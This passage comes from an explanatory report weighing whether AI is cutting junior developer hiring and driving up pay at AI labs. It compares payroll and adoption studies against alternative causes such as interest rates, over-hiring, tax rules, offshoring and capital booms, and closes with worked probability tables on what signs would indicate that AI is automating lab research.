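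This method removes the effects of anything that affects all of a company's jobs equally, but not the effects of causes specific to young developers, such as a decision to move simple coding work abroad. It can also mislead if a slump hits some jobs harder than others. For example, a company short of money might cancel new software projects but keep shipping orders from its warehouse.

Earlier versions of the ADP study emphasised within-company estimates, which put the relative decline at 13 per cent in July 2025 and 16 per cent two months later. The 19 per cent figure does not adjust for what was happening at each company. The latest within-company estimates still point to a decline, but they vary in precision and are sensitive to how the researchers process the data. Trouble at the companies that employ many young developers is therefore harder to rule out as a cause than it seemed in 2025.

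The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. Comparing only the most and least exposed groups, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points in young workers' employment growth, but the gap halved after they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a national survey (2 points) than in the payroll data (13 points). But in professional, information and financial services, the two gaps are similar, at 21 and 23 points. Many software developers work in these industries, so the discrepancy matters less for them than for the economy as a whole.

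### Companies that adopted AI

If AI is the cause, companies that use it should have cut back more than companies that don't. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tested this with the online career histories of about 65 million US workers. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 companies had done so.

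Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other companies from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 per cent lower relative to the others. Senior employment showed no such break. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same company gave about the same result. Junior jobs also fell more in exposed occupations, and adopters' advertisements for juniors became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do.

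Adopters employ only about 16 per cent of the workers in the data. If juniors make up the same share of staff everywhere, a 9 per cent fall at those companies would reduce overall junior employment by about 1.4 per cent. That is far too little to explain the gap in the payroll data, although many companies use AI without advertising for a specialist.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports contrary evidence from Denmark. It links a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to official records up to December 2024. Earnings and hours changed no differently for chatbot users than for comparable non-users, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. The number of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but the companies that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline.

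The two studies measure different kinds of AI adoption. Letting staff use a chatbot changes a company less than recruiting someone to reorganise its work around AI. But a company that recruits such a person may also be changing in other ways, such as spending more of its budget on experienced specialists. Both datasets end by early 2025, before coding agents could do hours of work on their own, so the Danish result doesn't rule out that agents have had an effect since.

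The decline among American adopters started in the first months of 2023, when AI could do little of a junior developer's job. Two years later, it still slowed experienced developers down in METR's first trial. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies cut hiring because they expected automation. Companies that overestimated AI may start recruiting again later. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says other causes probably explain the early part of the decline in its own data, because the fall in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments.

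### Developers of all ages

The United States still seems to be adding programmers, but slowly. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used a national household survey to count people in occupations that require a lot of programming. That number grew by almost 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1 per cent a year afterwards. After adjusting for how the industries that employ these workers were doing, annual growth slowed by about 3 percentage points.

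ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the country had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Crane and Soto's figures, by contrast, imply that the number of programmers grew by about a quarter between 2018 and the release of ChatGPT. Their definition includes other occupations, such as web developers and computer scientists, which may explain some of the difference. Combining the two sources into a single trend would be unwise.

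TPRI, a research group at Boston University, expects better tools to increase the number of developers, because lower prices and new products lead customers to buy more software (TPRI 2026). This productivity effect can raise total employment and still leave beginners worse off if the extra work goes to experienced people who direct AI.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates hurt companies that spend heavily now in the hope of profits years later, as many software companies do. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers which found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the rate increases started but before ChatGPT was released.

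Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, and that the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. The second point is stronger, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things. As they acknowledge, it may miss the effect on software. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at adopting companies respond differently to unexpected changes in interest rates.

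Technology companies also hired very quickly in 2021 and early 2022, and may have spent the following years correcting this. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 points for something else to explain.

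Over-hiring could still push the number of young developers below its old level, because the people hired in the boom get older. Suppose a company normally hires 25 graduates a year at age 22, and nobody leaves. In 2021 it hires 75, enough for three years, and then hires none for the next two.

| Year | Graduates hired | Developers aged 22–25 | Developers aged 26–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
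| 2021 | 75 | 150 | 100 |
| 2022 | 0 | 125 | 100 |
| 2023 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2024 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | 25 | 50 | 150 |
| 2026 | 25 | 75 | 125 |
| 2027 | 25 | 100 | 100 |

In 2025 this company has half its usual number of young developers, although AI has played no part and it is hiring normally again. It also has 50 per cent more developers in their late twenties than usual. The payroll data instead show a modest fall in that age group, so over-hiring is unlikely to be the main reason for the continuing decline among young developers.

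### Tax and offshoring

Until 2022, American companies could deduct the full cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent it. The law then required them to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and 15 years for work done abroad. A company with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' pay made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 of that pay in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in tax at the 21 per cent corporate rate.

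Offshoring may also contribute to the loss of entry-level software jobs in the US, since a company that has learned to work remotely can hire a beginner in India as easily as one in Ohio. US payroll records would show that the American job was gone, but not that it had moved abroad.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer the tax explanation by leaving out technology companies, and then computer occupations, from the data. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs is 19 points in the full sample, 17 without technology companies and 19 without computer occupations. To answer the offshoring explanation, they look at jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller, and find that young workers in the exposed ones have also done worse.

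These replies show that neither cause can explain the whole pattern across the economy. They are much weaker support for the claim that AI has reduced hiring of young developers, because the tests exclude software. Tax could explain the decline in software jobs even if AI explains the decline in customer service jobs.

Other evidence makes the tax explanation less convincing for software itself. The rule applied to developers of every age, but the number of older developers grew. Congress also restored the immediate deduction for domestic work starting with the 2025 tax year, and the gap for young workers across exposed jobs has kept growing since. Offshoring is harder to dismiss, because companies may prefer to move simple tasks abroad and keep experienced staff at home, which would produce much the same pattern by age as AI.

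### Hiring fell before wages

All the US studies that separate hiring from dismissals find that young workers are losing ground because companies hire fewer of them. In the payroll data, young people in the most exposed jobs have become less likely to leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that fewer juniors left companies that adopted AI, but that hiring fell even more. Job advertisements for juniors fell at the same time, which suggests that companies wanted fewer juniors rather than that they couldn't find any. However, advertisements are becoming a less reliable measure because AI makes it easy to post vacancies that employers have little intention of filling.

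In a March 2026 report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker sign of the same change in a national survey. They measured "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude at work, giving less weight to tasks that people and Claude do together. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75 per cent. After ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 per cent less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in the most exposed occupations, though the result was barely statistically significant. They found no clear rise in unemployment, but a graduate who can't find a programming job may take other work or stay at university, and so not be counted as unemployed.

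Base pay has hardly responded to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure to AI and starting salaries for young recruits. Young developers are a partial exception. Their pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the gap has since narrowed. Companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay. Fewer young people may also have wanted the job, as happened with the teamsters. The figures exclude bonuses and shares, so they would not show cuts to either.

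Hiring of beginners has slowed without a clear change in their pay beforehand. Experienced workers have done better. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew about 10 per cent, and starting salaries for older recruits rose modestly faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere. This is a weak version of the pattern expected in the ten-task example when AI takes over junior tasks first.

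### Automated coding and automated research

The payroll evidence is at most an early sign that AI is taking over the simpler parts of coding. If AI could do a developer's whole job, companies would have little reason to keep adding experienced developers. A decline in employment that spread steadily to older workers would be a more serious sign. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has already found muted evidence of such a decline among workers up to age 34 in occupations exposed to AI.

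Even if all coding were automated, much of AI research would not be. An ordinary developer usually starts with a description of what a program should do, and can often test within minutes whether it works. A researcher must first decide which question is worth asking, which is a large part of research taste, and may not find out for months whether it was a good one.

Designing an experiment also requires more than working code. Suppose a researcher compares a new version of attention with the standard one, but adjusts the new model's settings 20 times and the old model's only once. Even if the code is perfect, the new model may score higher only because of the extra adjustments. An improvement in a small model can also disappear in a large one, so researchers have to judge which results from small models are worth the expense of testing in larger ones.

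AI labs have to decide which experiments get chips. A software company can spend a few dollars to have AI write five versions of a feature, then keep the best one. A lab with five promising ideas may have enough compute to test only one at full scale, so it still needs someone who can pick the right one. AI coding makes that choice harder because more ideas reach the stage where they compete for chips.

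People learn these skills mostly through practice, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained this way. A fall in junior coding jobs is therefore compatible with rising pay for senior researchers, but it is more worrying for junior research engineers, whose work is closer to ordinary software development.

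Payroll data would also be a poor way to detect the automation of research itself. Even if all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were in the ADP sample, they would make up only 0.1 to 0.15 per cent of it, so a lab could stop hiring researchers without visibly changing the national figures.

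## Other explanations for high pay and slower hiring at labs

Meta's bidding war and hiring pause in 2025 came before AI could do much of the research, so causes other than automation probably affected pay and hiring. Those causes may still matter, and several could affect the same lab in the same year.

### Why labs might pay more

Labs with plenty of capital can pay more for the same work, and rising valuations make staff who hold shares richer. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic employees had cashed out $14 billion of shares. Such gains can shrink quickly. When the Chinese robot maker Unitree went public in August 2026, 11 employees briefly held stock worth about 500 million yuan ($70 million) each, according to 凤凰网科技. Within days the price had fallen 46 per cent from its peak.

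Abundant capital explains high pay better than it explains whom labs hire. A lab with money to spare should also hire more junior staff, but the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell by two thirds during a boom.

More compute per researcher could also raise pay, even if AI did no research, because each person could run more experiments. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and its staff about 2.8-fold, so compute spending per employee has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If research depends on labour and compute in the proportions Tadepalli assumed, the value of an extra researcher rises by about 17 per cent a year. This could explain a steady rise in typical pay, but not why stars earn ten times as much as their colleagues.

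Top researchers may be worth more because mistakes are expensive when labs use so much compute. Recruiters cited by 宁明亮Seerning say that training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million, and that one excellent person might save about $10 million of that.

Labs may also pay a lot for a rival's staff to get its trade secrets. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* reports that ByteDance's main AI research team lost nearly 70 technical specialists in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent. A group that size could probably reproduce many of its old employer's methods from memory. But secrets go out of date, so this motive should raise pay much more for people who have just switched labs than for people who stay. It doesn't easily explain why most researchers at leading labs earn about a million dollars a year.

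When few employers compete for workers, pay normally stays down because workers have fewer places to go. But it can rise for star researchers if those employers are rich and afraid of one another. The employers do have money to spend. According to 宁明亮Seerning, the four largest cloud companies plan more than $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

宁明亮Seerning therefore expects top pay to last only as long as the buyers have cash. Pay might fall faster if, in the same quarter, capital spending shrank, free cash flow stayed negative, borrowing slowed and credit became more expensive. This explanation fits China well because the best researchers there have become more expensive while fewer companies build large models. It doesn't explain high pay for ordinary researchers.

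Immigration limits reduce the supply of researchers, which should raise pay for those already in the country. The $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas is only 2.5 per cent of four years' pay for a researcher earning $1 million a year, but a third of the first year's pay for a beginner earning $300,000, so it might discourage junior hiring in particular. The fee took effect in September 2025, three months before Anthropic's advertisements for juniors began to fall most sharply. But Anthropic's managers said they needed fewer juniors because of AI, and a lab that still wanted beginners could have hired more Americans. Pay has also risen steeply in China, where US visa rules don't restrict hiring.

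California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for some time after they leave. A researcher there can accept a better offer and start almost at once, so employers have to respond to every serious bid. This probably makes bidding wars fiercer, but it can't explain why one began in 2025, because the rule dates from 1872. Britain and China allow some non-compete agreements, and labs pay very well there too.

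### Why labs might hire less

A reorganisation can stop hiring for a few months, as it may have done at Meta. Meta loses about 19 per cent of its research scientists a year, according to estimates by People in AI that 宁明亮Seerning cites. At that rate, a three-month pause would shrink the group by almost 5 per cent.

Budget pressure could last longer, and OpenAI is the lab to watch for it. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its internal forecast, according to 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026). The company has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. It now reportedly wants employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026), which could move vacancies from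 research to sales.

OpenAI still had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. Sina's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) puts its operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, so the cash would cover about three years of losses at that rate. Cancelling plans to hire 1,000 researchers at $1 million each would save $1 billion a year, or 2 per cent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. But vacancies are easier to cancel than chip contracts, so a lab short of money might cut hiring first even though doing so would save little.

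Labs might also prefer to attribute a hiring slowdown to AI or safety instead of money. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. According to 张 in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*, some commentators suspected that the call would give the companies an excuse to cut spending later. This was speculation, and Anthropic is unlikely to have been short of money, since it raised about $81 billion two months after the call. If labs did slow down for safety, however, they might hire fewer researchers even though AI could not replace them.

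### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

If high valuations explain researchers' pay, pay should fall when valuations do. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. By early December Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost over 30 per cent of its value since its October peak, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia issuing one-time stock grants in effort to avert employee departures* (2026).

| | If it fell with share prices | If it held up or rose | Evidence by early December |
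|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to recruits | High valuations had been raising pay | Labs value researchers highly for other reasons | One unconfirmed offer of $40 million |
| Share grants to existing staff | Employers are less worried about losing people | Employers still want to keep them | Extra grants at Nvidia |
| Hiring | Budgets are tight, or AI is doing more of the work | Labs still need people | Latest Anthropic headcount is from September, before the fall |

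Nvidia's response is the clearest evidence. It gave some employees special grants that vest over two years instead of the usual four, and brought grants planned for March 2027 forward to December, according to RYT9's *Nvidia เร่งแจกหุ้นพิเศษให้พนักงาน หวังสกัดบุคลากรไหลออกหลังราคาหุ้นทรุด*. If an employee received $400,000 of shares at the October peak, vesting over four years, a 30 per cent fall would cut their value from $100,000 to $70,000 a year. An extra $60,000 vesting over two years would make up the difference over that period.

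Nvidia evidently thought some of its staff were worth more than their shrunken pay packages. But it mainly designs chips. Its shares also fell after a scandal involving its chief executive, who resigned and returned 11 days later, and it may have feared departures for that reason too.

The reported $40 million offer is much weaker evidence. The investor Jason Calacanis said on a podcast in November that Anthropic had offered a new computer science graduate $40 million in shares over four years. That would be $10 million a year, about eight times Anthropic's average cost per employee. If the claim is true, trade secrets are an unlikely explanation, since a new graduate probably knows few of them. Junior hiring overall could also have fallen sharply despite one such offer.

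The test is less informative about the labs themselves, because their valuations held up much better than Nvidia's. Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading, while the main US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

OpenAI did worse. Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026) reported that the lab had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) reported that it cut its target to about $20 billion as investors pulled back. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even so, that valuation was 2.5 times the $500 billion at which employees had sold shares in October 2025. Most OpenAI researchers had therefore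 become richer over the year, and the lab had little need to replace lost pay.

Share prices also depend partly on what investors expect from AI. The Nasdaq fell 1 per cent after the September call for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Even if automation was the reason for high pay, pay and share prices could fall together because labs and investors had both come to expect slower automation.

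Researchers' moves may also affect share prices. *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* (Puri, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 5 per cent in June as two of its best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left for rivals. The fall cut Alphabet's market value by $264 billion. Shazeer was one of the Character.AI founders Google had rehired through a $2.7 billion deal with the company. If the departures caused even 1 per cent of the fall, they cost shareholders about as much as Google paid in that deal.

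### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the most likely effect of each cause on its own. AI use is rising almost everywhere, so "no change" in the last column means AI use rises no faster than it otherwise would. The bold entries together distinguish automation from the other explanations.

| Explanation | Star pay | Average pay | Junior hiring | Total headcount | Compute per researcher | AI use per researcher |
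|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does junior tasks, but labs still need seniors | Up | Up | **Down** | **Up** | Up | **Up sharply** |
| AI does nearly all research | High, then down | Flat or down | Down | **Down while research output rises** | Up | **Up sharply** |
| Plentiful capital, high valuations | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up a little |
| More compute per researcher | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up | No change |
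| Trade secrets | Up for people who switch labs | Little change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Few bidders, large budgets | Up | Flat | Down | Flat or down across the industry | Up | No change |
| Immigration limits and fees | Up a little | Up | Down for recruits from abroad | Down a little | Up a little | No change |
| No non-compete agreements | Up | Up | No change | No change | No change | No change |
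| Reorganisation | No change | No change | Brief pause | Brief dip | No change | No change |
| Budget pressure | Flat or down | Flat or down | Down | Down | Flat or down | Flat or down |
| Publicity | Reports exaggerate it | No change | Company credits AI for any fall | No change | No change | Reports exaggerate it |

Pay for star researchers is nearly useless for telling these explanations apart, because so many of them predict that it will rise. Junior hiring is more informative when total headcount is also known. If both fall, the lab may be short of money. If junior hiring falls while headcount and AI use per researcher grow quickly, automation of junior tasks is a more likely explanation.

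Anthropic fits that description. People in AI estimates that its research staff grew by about 150 per cent in the year to August 2026, so it is not yet cutting researchers. But a rich company that preferred experienced people and could use its own AI cheaply would look much the same from outside.

### How much each sign should change a forecast

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will soon do nearly all of a lab's research, and an 80 per cent chance that the lab is merely in a capital boom. The outsider then learns that the lab pays its top researchers enormous sums. If such pay is 80 per cent likely when automation is near and 70 per cent likely in a boom, this should barely change the outsider's estimate. Out of 100 labs with these odds, 16 would be near automation and pay that much, and 56 would be in a boom and pay that much. The chance that automation is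 near rises only from 20 per cent to 16 in 72, or about 22 per cent.

Now suppose the lab's research staff shrinks over the next year while its research output and AI use rise. That might happen at 30 per cent of labs near automation but only 3 per cent of the others. Each row of the table starts from 22 per cent, and all the probabilities are made up.

| What the outsider sees next | Likelihood if automation is near | Likelihood otherwise | New chance that automation is near |
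|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff falls (nothing else known) | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Research staff falls while output and AI use rise | 30% | 3% | 74% |
| That combination does not appear | 70% | 97% | 17% |

A fall in staff is much weaker evidence on its own because budget pressure or a reorganisation could also cause it. An outsider should also judge staff, output and AI use together, not as three independent pieces of evidence. A lab whose AI improves will often see both its AI use and its output rise, so counting them separately would count some of the same information more than once.

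### False alarms

Errors in outsiders' data would weaken even the best sign. If the data wrongly showed the combination in 5 per cent of cases where it was absent, seeing it would raise the chance to 55 per cent instead of 74.

An outsider who combined published staffing figures could wrongly conclude that Anthropic was losing researchers very quickly. According to People in AI, nearly three quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the past year. Together with growth of 150 per cent, this implies that about a third of the researchers who were there a year earlier had left or no longer counted as researchers. Yet People in AI also ranks Meta's departure rate, 19 per cent, as the highest among four frontier labs. The figures may use different definitions.

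Watching more labs also produces more false alarms. If a lab has a 3 per cent chance each year of showing the combination for unrelated reasons, someone who follows five labs for two years has about a one in four chance of seeing it at least once.

### Missed signals

In the example, 70 per cent of labs near automation never show both high pay and slower hiring, so the absence of this pattern lowers the chance that a lab is near automation only from 22 to 17 per cent. Such a lab might not show the pattern because it is growing and needs more researchers to check AI's work, or because a takeoff is too fast for headcount to adjust.

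A lab could also keep hiring to hide automation, for instance to stop rivals from realising how far ahead it was. This would be cheap. Keeping 500 unneeded researchers at $1 million each would cost Anthropic $500 million a year, or just over 1 per cent of what it now spends on compute and infrastructure.

If a lab employed researchers for show, its pay and headcount would look normal, but its use of compute probably would not. The lab would have little reason to give those researchers scarce chips. An auditor might find that researchers were choosing and running a shrinking share of the experiments even as the number of researchers grew.
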